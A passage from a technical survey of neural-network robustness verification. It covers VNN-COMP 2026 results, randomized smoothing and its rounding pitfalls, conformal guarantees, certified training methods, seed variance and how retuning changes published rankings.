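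| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
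| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

As in 2025, the best tools used linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. SuperSimple uses CROWN and optimised slopes but never splits, so its results show where splitting matters. It produced 120 proofs on a malware-detection benchmark, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, but none on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, where α,β-CROWN produced 127. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images for which plain CROWN could produce a proof.

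Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score in its first year. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the software from a person's instructions. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Most of these methods were already public, so the result mainly shows how quickly two people with an AI model can now build a competitive verifier.

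Vibecheck produced 98% as many proofs as the winner, α,β-CROWN. Its largest loss to α,β-CROWN, 38.9 points, came from a traffic-sign benchmark on which no tool proved anything and all points came from counterexamples. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN, though false proofs can go undetected.

### Size and difficulty

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The table shows four benchmarks from 2026, with the number of instances α,β-CROWN decided:

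| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

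α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the transformers, because their benchmark leaves out the images that a method like CROWN could easily prove and allows much less time. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the early ReLUs stable, but others allow all 150,528 pixels to change.

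Transformers also contain functions that are harder to handle than ReLUs, such as softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. One split divides a ReLU into two exactly linear pieces, but softmax is curved, and its pieces stay curved however often the verifier splits it. Splitting therefore reduces the approximation error but cannot remove it.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it finished tenth overall. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. So ACT's result alone is weak evidence that it handles transformers better than α,β-CROWN.

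In ReLU networks, the number of unstable ReLUs often matters more than the total number of parameters. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose a ReLU is always active, so that it simply returns z. For any number t inside the range of z, we can replace it with two unstable ReLUs:

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

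The network's outputs and true robustness stay the same, but the verifier now has two more ReLUs to approximate or split. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances of this benchmark, which includes original and rewritten networks. PyRAT decided 94, and SuperSimple, which cannot split, decided 52.

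## Certifying with random noise and statistics

Bound propagation and branch and bound follow a network's arithmetic layer by layer, and they slow down as the number of unstable ReLUs grows. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network many times on noisy copies of the input, so it works with any architecture and with very large networks. But its guarantee applies to a new classifier that answers by majority vote, and has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

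### Voting over noisy copies

Let f be the original classifier, usually called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number and returns the class that f is most likely to choose. Let p be the probability of that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above 1/2, g gives the same answer at every point within L2 distance

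R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
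3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the class gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.15. Within that radius, an attacker could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 100 pixels by about 0.1 each. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the share would be the same, but the lower bound would drop to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

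Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 1.91. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to 2.17. Certifying larger radii therefore takes more noise, which makes f less accurate. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, measured the trade-off on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each L2 radius:

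| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 60.0 | 46.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 41.0 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 38.0 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

The zeros begin where the radius passes the limit for a unanimous vote, which is about 3.8σ.

### Why the radius holds

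Suppose an attacker moves the input x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The vote can change only if f now assigns the original class to at most half of the copies.

We know only that f returns the original class with probability p in the old cloud. The proof therefore uses the worst classifier that fits this fact, the one that returns the original class least often in the new cloud. Points further along the direction of the move are more likely in the new cloud relative to the old one, and the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on how far along they are. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with the original class behind it and another class beyond it.

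For the old cloud to have a share p behind the boundary, the boundary must lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share behind it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the case with 99,000 votes, the boundary is 1.15 away, and a move of 1.15 produces a tie. Because such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The vote of a real network may be robust further out.

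The two-input example network comes close to this worst case. The failure nearest to (0, 0) is at (1.25, 0), and the boundary is flat around that point. With σ = 0.5, the exact value of p is about 0.9936 and the radius is 1.245, almost the full distance to the failure.

### The guarantee belongs to the vote

Suppose the example network has an extra fault that makes it give the wrong answer whenever x₁ is between 0.1 and 0.1001. It then has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1, and a complete verifier would find one. But fewer than one in 10,000 noisy copies land in that strip, so a certificate with a radius of about 1.24 is still correct for the vote, though it would be false for the network itself.

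Users therefore get the guarantee only if they deploy the vote, which means running the network many times per prediction. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues made each prediction in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions with a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

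Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 attempts would produce at most ten false certificates on average. A certificate can be wrong only if the noise samples drawn during certification make the lower bound on p too high. When the bound is correct, no change within the radius can alter the majority class.

Certification needs many more runs of the network than prediction. In 2019, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one GPU. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. RRISE trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, and calibrates the predicted radii on sample data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, and reports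 certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

### L-infinity limits on large images

An L2 radius of R covers every change of up to R/√d per input value, where d is the number of input values. A radius of 1.15 therefore covers an L-infinity distance of 0.041 on MNIST, 0.021 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on ImageNet. The ImageNet distance is smaller than one of the 255 steps between black and white.

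Other kinds of noise do not solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution. They proved that, for a broad class of such distributions, the largest L-infinity radius one can certify from the class probabilities also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a fixed radius, any noise that works for every base classifier must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels, until it drowns out the image.

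These results limit what anyone can prove from the votes alone. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) mentions a method that uses more information about the base classifier but is 100 times slower. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can increase with resolution, which may offset part of the loss.

On CIFAR-10, we can roughly compare these results with deterministic proofs. Any change within an L-infinity distance of 2/255 is also within an L2 radius of 0.43, where the networks in the table above have a certified accuracy of at least 60%. α,β-CROWN certified 66% at 2/255 on a network trained for that purpose. At 8/255, the required L2 radius is 1.74, and the best smoothed network certifies between 11% and 18% of images, while *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists a network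 with 35% certified accuracy. The smoothed networks were at a disadvantage because they were trained for L2 changes.

### False certificates from rounding

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein showed how badly this can go wrong with a classifier that has a single input x. It returns class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255,

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. In computer arithmetic it held for every one of 100,000 noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, the standard procedure therefore certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9 around a, although the vote at 0, only 0.82 away, is class 0.

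The trick also works on images. A two-class CIFAR-10 classifier built with it had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, yet every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

Their correction rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level and draws these rounded values directly, using random integers. The one-input classifier then gets a correct radius of only 0.6. If all images share the same noise samples, the correction adds negligible time, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. Each certificate remains valid individually, but sharing the samples means that the certificates' errors are no longer independent.

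The accuracies in the table above come from the corrected procedure, and those from the standard procedure differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. Rounding therefore made little difference for the ordinary networks Voráček and Hein tested, but this does not rule out false certificates for other networks. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also describes rounding attacks on smoothing, but does not examine how their success rate relates to the error probability that smoothing already allows. Deterministic verifiers can have rounding faults too.

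### Results from 2025 and 2026

When Cohen and colleagues first applied the method to ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Many later gains came from putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is often a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

A diffusion model's mistakes can produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that makes these mistakes especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best L2 results up to that time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

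Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level σ separately for each input. This could break the theorem, because a nearby input might get a different σ. They therefore use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice stays constant nearby, and a second one to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0 (a relative gain of 20% would turn 40% accuracy into 48%). On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. Predictions take about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

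*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that its method, HyCAS, reaches a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. Both figures are the highest in the paper's own comparison. But the CIFAR-10 result is no better than the 46.6% that Voráček and Hein measured on a network published in 2019, although they tested only 500 images and that network may have had extra training data.

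HyCAS also has a reported certified accuracy of 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. At that noise level, the largest radius the standard certificate can give with 100,000 noisy copies is 0.95, and reaching 2.0 would take about 10¹⁶ copies. At least some of the HyCAS figures must therefore rest on a different kind of certificate, so they are hard to compare with the others.

### Conformal guarantees

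Conformal methods keep the original network but do not cover every allowed input. They use a random sample to estimate how large an error is likely to be on new inputs drawn in the same way. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe one version in the verifier NNV:

1. Train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate the original, and compute a set containing all its possible outputs.
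2. Draw random inputs from the allowed region and measure the surrogate's error on each.
3. Enlarge the output set by an error bound taken from the top of this sample.
4. Report "unsat" if the enlarged set contains no violation.

Suppose the bound is the largest error among m random samples. If more than 0.1% of inputs had a larger error, the chance that no sample included one of them would be less than 0.999^m, which is 0.1% for m = 6,905. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples per property, which is enough for the same confidence even if the bound is the second-largest error. With at least 99.9% confidence, the set enlarged by this bound contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution.

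They tested three of the 72 properties in a benchmark for TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. Each test took about two minutes and returned "unsat". They state that the set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so this "unsat" is weaker than a proof.

The difference matters most against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. In the faulty example network, the strip of wrong answers makes up 0.005% of the square at epsilon = 1. A uniform sample of 9,230 points has a 63% chance of missing it. A conformal guarantee for 99.9% of inputs could hold even though the network is not robust on the whole square.

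Conformal methods are useful where smoothing and deterministic proofs both work poorly. One example is segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. If smoothing certifies each pixel separately with a 0.1% chance of error, the bound on the chance of any error reaches 100% at 1,000 pixels. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead compute one set for all outputs together. They also replace the trained surrogate with one built from sampled outputs, so the method can handle changes to the entire image.

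### Whether statistical certificates count as verification

| | Sound deterministic verifier | Randomized smoothing | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | The given network | The majority vote | The given network |
| Inputs covered | Every allowed input | Every input within the radius | All but a small share, under a chosen sampling distribution |
| Chance that the guarantee is false | None | Stated, often 0.1% | Stated, 0.1% in the TinyYOLO test |

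Surveys of certified robustness treat smoothing as verification. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines verification broadly enough to include methods that wrongly certify a non-robust input with a small, fixed probability. It lists smoothing beside deterministic proofs and emphasises that smoothing had scaled to ImageNet, while complete verifiers had reached only CIFAR-10. That gap has since narrowed, as α,β-CROWN's proofs for VGG-16 show.

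VNN-COMP has a narrower scope, since each instance in the 2026 competition consists of a fixed network, a property and a time limit. A certificate for a vote over noisy copies of the input does not show whether that network has the property, because the vote is a different classifier. Smoothing does address the usual robustness question for someone who will deploy the vote, and a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong may be acceptable to them.

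Conformal methods do analyse the fixed network, and two competition entries, NNV and its Python successor n2v, offer them. NNV's is for larger networks and inputs. Both teams describe the guarantees as probabilistic. The competition's scoring rules have no separate category for such answers.

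## Training networks that can be certified

Randomized smoothing obtains certificates by replacing the network with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Developers can instead keep the network and change how they train it. Adversarial training and certified training both try to reduce the highest loss in the perturbation set. Adversarial training minimizes the loss found by an attack, which may be lower than this maximum. Certified training minimizes a provable upper bound on the maximum.

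### Two estimates of the worst-case loss

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss on the training images. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues proposed using the highest loss in the perturbation set B(x) around each image x instead:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x′, y), with x′ in B(x),

where y is the correct class. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so both kinds of training replace it with something cheaper:

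adversarial loss = the loss at the worst point an attack found
verified loss = the loss computed from a proved lower bound on the margin

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. In the two-input example at epsilon = 1, the methods from the previous sections give these losses:

| Method | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
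| Attack that stays at the centre | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Attack that succeeds in finding the lowest margin | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Intervals | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.47. Adversarial training with the weak attack would have almost nothing left to improve, and certified training with intervals would be correcting an error that does not exist.

That correction can still be useful, because it makes the network easier to verify. Suppose training removes x₂ from the example, so that h₁ and h₂ both become ReLU(x₁). The lowest margin at epsilon = 1 is still 0.5, but interval arithmetic can now prove it, and the verified loss falls from 1.70 to 0.47. However, the network can no longer use any information in x₂. Similarly, certified training can lower real networks' accuracy on unmodified images, which researchers call standard accuracy.

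### Mixing the two losses

Early certified training used the verified loss almost alone, usually with interval bound propagation (IBP), the method of computing a range for every node. The best recent methods combine it with an attack. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced MTL-IBP, which simply takes a weighted average:

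loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure interval training. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.09. An earlier method, SABR, covers the same range by running an attack, then computing interval bounds only for a small box around the point the attack found. A setting controls the size of the box, from a single point to the whole perturbation set.

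A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier produces them after training.

De Palma and colleagues varied α and checked the resulting networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For MTL-IBP, the best balance between standard and certified accuracy was at an α of about 0.5 when the L-infinity distance was 8/255, and between 0.001 and 0.01 when it was 2/255. At small distances, branch and bound can often complete a proof that intervals alone cannot, so training needs to put less weight on tight interval bounds.

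### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Networks trained with intervals have often done better than networks trained with linear relaxations, even though intervals are the loosest common bound. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this.

One is that tighter bounds can jump. CROWN commonly gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU a slope of 1 if u is greater than −l, and 0 otherwise. Take a network with the margin 0.5 + ReLU(z) − 0.8z, where z ranges from −1 to u:

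| Upper end of z | Interval bound | Linear bound | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.99 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| u = 1.01 | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

The linear bound is at least as good in both rows, but it jumps by 0.59 after a tiny change in the network, while the interval bound changes smoothly. Training follows gradients, which describe only gradual changes and don't reflect such jumps. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that Jovanović and colleagues attributed the poor results of tighter bounds to these discontinuities and to a harder optimisation problem.

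Another proposed reason is that interval training changes the network so that interval bounds become tighter. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that interval training, unlike training with other bounds, improves "propagation tightness", a measure of how close the interval bounds come to the true ranges. In the two-input example, the interval range of the margin is twice as wide as the true range, but removing x₂ makes them equal. A bound that is loose on an ordinary network may therefore be tight on a network trained with it.

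De Palma and colleagues also tested whether a closer estimate of the worst-case loss leads to a better network. They trained networks with MTL-IBP and two similar methods, using five values of α at each distance, and approximated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. The networks with the best combination of standard and worst-case loss were not always those whose training loss was most accurate. Their training losses overestimated the worst-case loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

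Tighter bounds sometimes help. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the output, clearly beats pure interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when researchers tune both methods carefully. At 8/255, it works best if training switches almost entirely to intervals by the end.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

If a network has an L2 Lipschitz limit of K, moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most K·d. The gap between two scores changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it can shrink by at most √2·K·d. An input with margin m is therefore robust at every L2 distance below

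m / (√2·K).

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.5, this certifies a distance of 0.35. The calculation needs only one run of the network, since K is known in advance.

Finding a small enough K is difficult. The product of the layers' limits is usually far too large, as it was for AlexNet, but Li and colleagues note that it can be tight for networks trained or designed to have small limits.

The two-input example shows why the design matters. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches every L2 distance by exactly √2. A ReLU never increases a distance, and adding h₁ and h₂ stretches it by at most √2. The margin therefore changes by at most √2 × √2 = 2 times the L2 distance the input moves. Since the margin at the centre is 2.5, the certificate covers L2 distances below 1.25, the exact distance to the nearest failure. For L-infinity, each of the two layers can double a distance,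 so the bound is 4 and the certificate covers only distances below 0.625, the same as interval arithmetic.

Many Lipschitz networks use layers that, like the first layer here, stretch all directions equally in L2 distance. Multiplying the layers' limits then gives a nearly tight limit for the whole network, and training only has to produce large margins. But a fixed limit restricts which functions the network can learn.

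Other designs limit how much a network's output can change relative to the L-infinity distance between inputs. De Palma and colleagues report that one of them, SortNet, reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 53.35% and 35.44% for their own MTL-IBP network. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy was 56.94%, below MTL-IBP's 63.24%.

### The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

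Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark of hard-to-verify networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* contains six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The table shows the three standard-width networks. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

| Images and distance | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
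|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second limit. These unfinished checks alone took about 35 days of computing time.

Adversarial training gives empirical robust accuracy much higher than these certified figures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network with about 94% standard accuracy and about 74% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, more than twice the certified accuracy in the table. Empirical robust accuracy should be at least as high at 2/255, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

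The gap is also large on ImageNet. In 2023 De Palma and colleagues cited an empirical robust accuracy of 57.70% at 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, at only 1/255 and on smaller versions of the images, and they raised it to 13.30%.

### Three possible causes of the gap

The gap between the empirical accuracy of one network and the certified accuracy of another has three parts:

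- The attack may miss counterexamples, which makes the adversarially trained network look too robust.
- The network from certified training may really be less robust.
- The verifier may fail to prove properties that are true, which makes that network look less robust than it is.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the total gap is about 38 percentage points. Failed proofs account for at most 1.34 of them, because the verifier decided every other image. The remaining 37 points or so come from missed counterexamples and a weaker network. Nobody has measured exactly how much each contributes, since that would require verifying the large adversarially trained network.

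Missed counterexamples could explain all 37 points only if AutoAttack had failed to find adversarial examples for half of the images that survived it. The evidence from small networks makes this unlikely. Verification confirmed AutoAttack's result to within 0.64 points on one MNIST network, and Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences. The difference at 8/255 is therefore probably mainly because the certified network is less robust. Even the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 44% accuracy against AutoAttack, above the certified network's upper limit of 36.83%.

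Part of the gap comes from size rather than training method, since the certified networks in the table have only seven layers and the 2024 network is far larger.

Failed proofs matter more at 2/255, especially without branch and bound. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 63.24% with branch and bound but only 51.35% with CROWN alone. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained networks with the published settings and measured both sides of the gap:

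| Training, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The IBP network is easier to verify, with certified accuracy only about 4 points below its accuracy under attack. The gap is almost 19 points for the MTL-IBP network, but that network is more accurate and probably more robust. A powerful verifier can certify many of the undecided images in that gap.

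Changing a trained network can also make proofs easier. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, reduced a network's weights layer by layer, setting many to zero, while requiring it to give the same answers on a set of validation images. Accuracy stayed similar, but verifiers could prove robustness for up to 76 times as many MNIST images. For networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, the largest increases were 24-fold and 34-fold. The changes may also have made the networks more robust, so these increases may not come only from tighter proofs.

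Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the weakness of certified networks by letting them learn from an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues instead match the teacher's output probabilities:

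loss = (1 − α) × difference between the teacher's probabilities at x and the new network's at the attacked input + α × interval loss.

In the same setup, matching probabilities gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching hidden values. De Palma found that the new networks had much higher certified accuracy than their teachers, and better combinations of standard and certified accuracy than networks given the same certified training without a teacher. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from current training methods rather than from the need for a proof.

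### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Different seeds therefore produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this affects certified accuracy. They trained ten small networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

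| Dataset | L-infinity distance | Average certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The networks' ordinary accuracies were almost identical, with standard deviations of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. This is partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy.

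Le and Cao compared these results with 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and no paper gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing because they are smaller than the largest standard deviations on both datasets.

That conclusion goes too far, because the ten networks in each group had ordinary training and the 11 papers study certified training methods. The MNIST distances are also about 40 times smaller than the 0.3 usually used in certified training. Around these distances, the average falls from 82% to 22% within 0.002, so a slight difference between networks changes the result for many images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated certified training with three seeds per setting and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points.

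Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that do well on some images do well on others, by comparing each network's results on the first and last 50 images. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. The best result from many seeds may therefore not carry over to new images.

A certificate remains valid despite this variation because the proof applies to one trained network, whichever seed produced it. The variation matters when researchers use one or two networks to claim that a training method is better.

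### What careful tuning does to published rankings

Certified training has many settings, including the weight α, the learning rate and how quickly epsilon grows during training. Researchers usually publish one combination per method, and often tune their own method more carefully than older ones. *CTBENCH* (2024) retested many methods with systematic tuning. Almost all beat their published results, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank considerably.

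Kaulen and colleagues went further and compared methods over a whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each. They used cheap proofs during the search, then ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. From these they kept the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one accuracy without losing on the other. The table compares published results with one point from each new front, giving standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

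| Images and distance | Method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
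| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

In the published TinyImageNet results, MTL-IBP beats SABR by almost 9 points in standard accuracy and almost 6 in certified accuracy. After retuning, SABR has slightly higher standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP leads by only 1.6 points in certified accuracy. Most of the published difference came from tuning. At 8/255, plain interval training is competitive with methods published years later.

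Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these settings on the test images, which makes the results better than they would be on new images. They did the same in their main comparison to keep the figures comparable. When they instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the training images, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method. The published accuracies, including the retuned ones in the table, are therefore probably too high.

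They treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they measured. This rule is lenient for comparing single runs, because two equally good methods that both had a standard deviation of 0.5 would differ by more than 0.5 points about half the time. On MNIST at 0.3, the best retuned certified accuracies for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all lie between 93.5% and 94.0%, so ranking these three methods there would mean very little.

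## Checking whether a proof can be trusted

The certified accuracies in the previous section are correct only if the verifier is correct. When a verifier returns a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that one input. A reported proof is much harder to check because it covers every input in the perturbation set. In the two-input example at epsilon = 1, 32-bit arithmetic allows about 2.1 billion values for each input, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A computer that tested a billion pairs per second would take about 144 years to test them all.

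A method that is sound in theory can still produce a false proof. The verifier may ignore rounding, its code may contain a bug, or the deployed network may differ from the one it analysed.

### Rounding errors

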